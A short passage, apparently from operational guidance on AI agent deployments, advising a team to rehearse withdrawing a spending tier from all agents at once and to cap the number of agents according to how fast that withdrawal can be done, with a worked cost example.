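Before each expansion, the team should also practise withdrawing the tier from every agent at once and measure how long it takes. If it takes two days and each agent can spend $500 a day, 100 agents could spend $100,000 before the last one stops. An operator willing to lose $10,000 should stay at ten agents until it can withdraw the tier faster.
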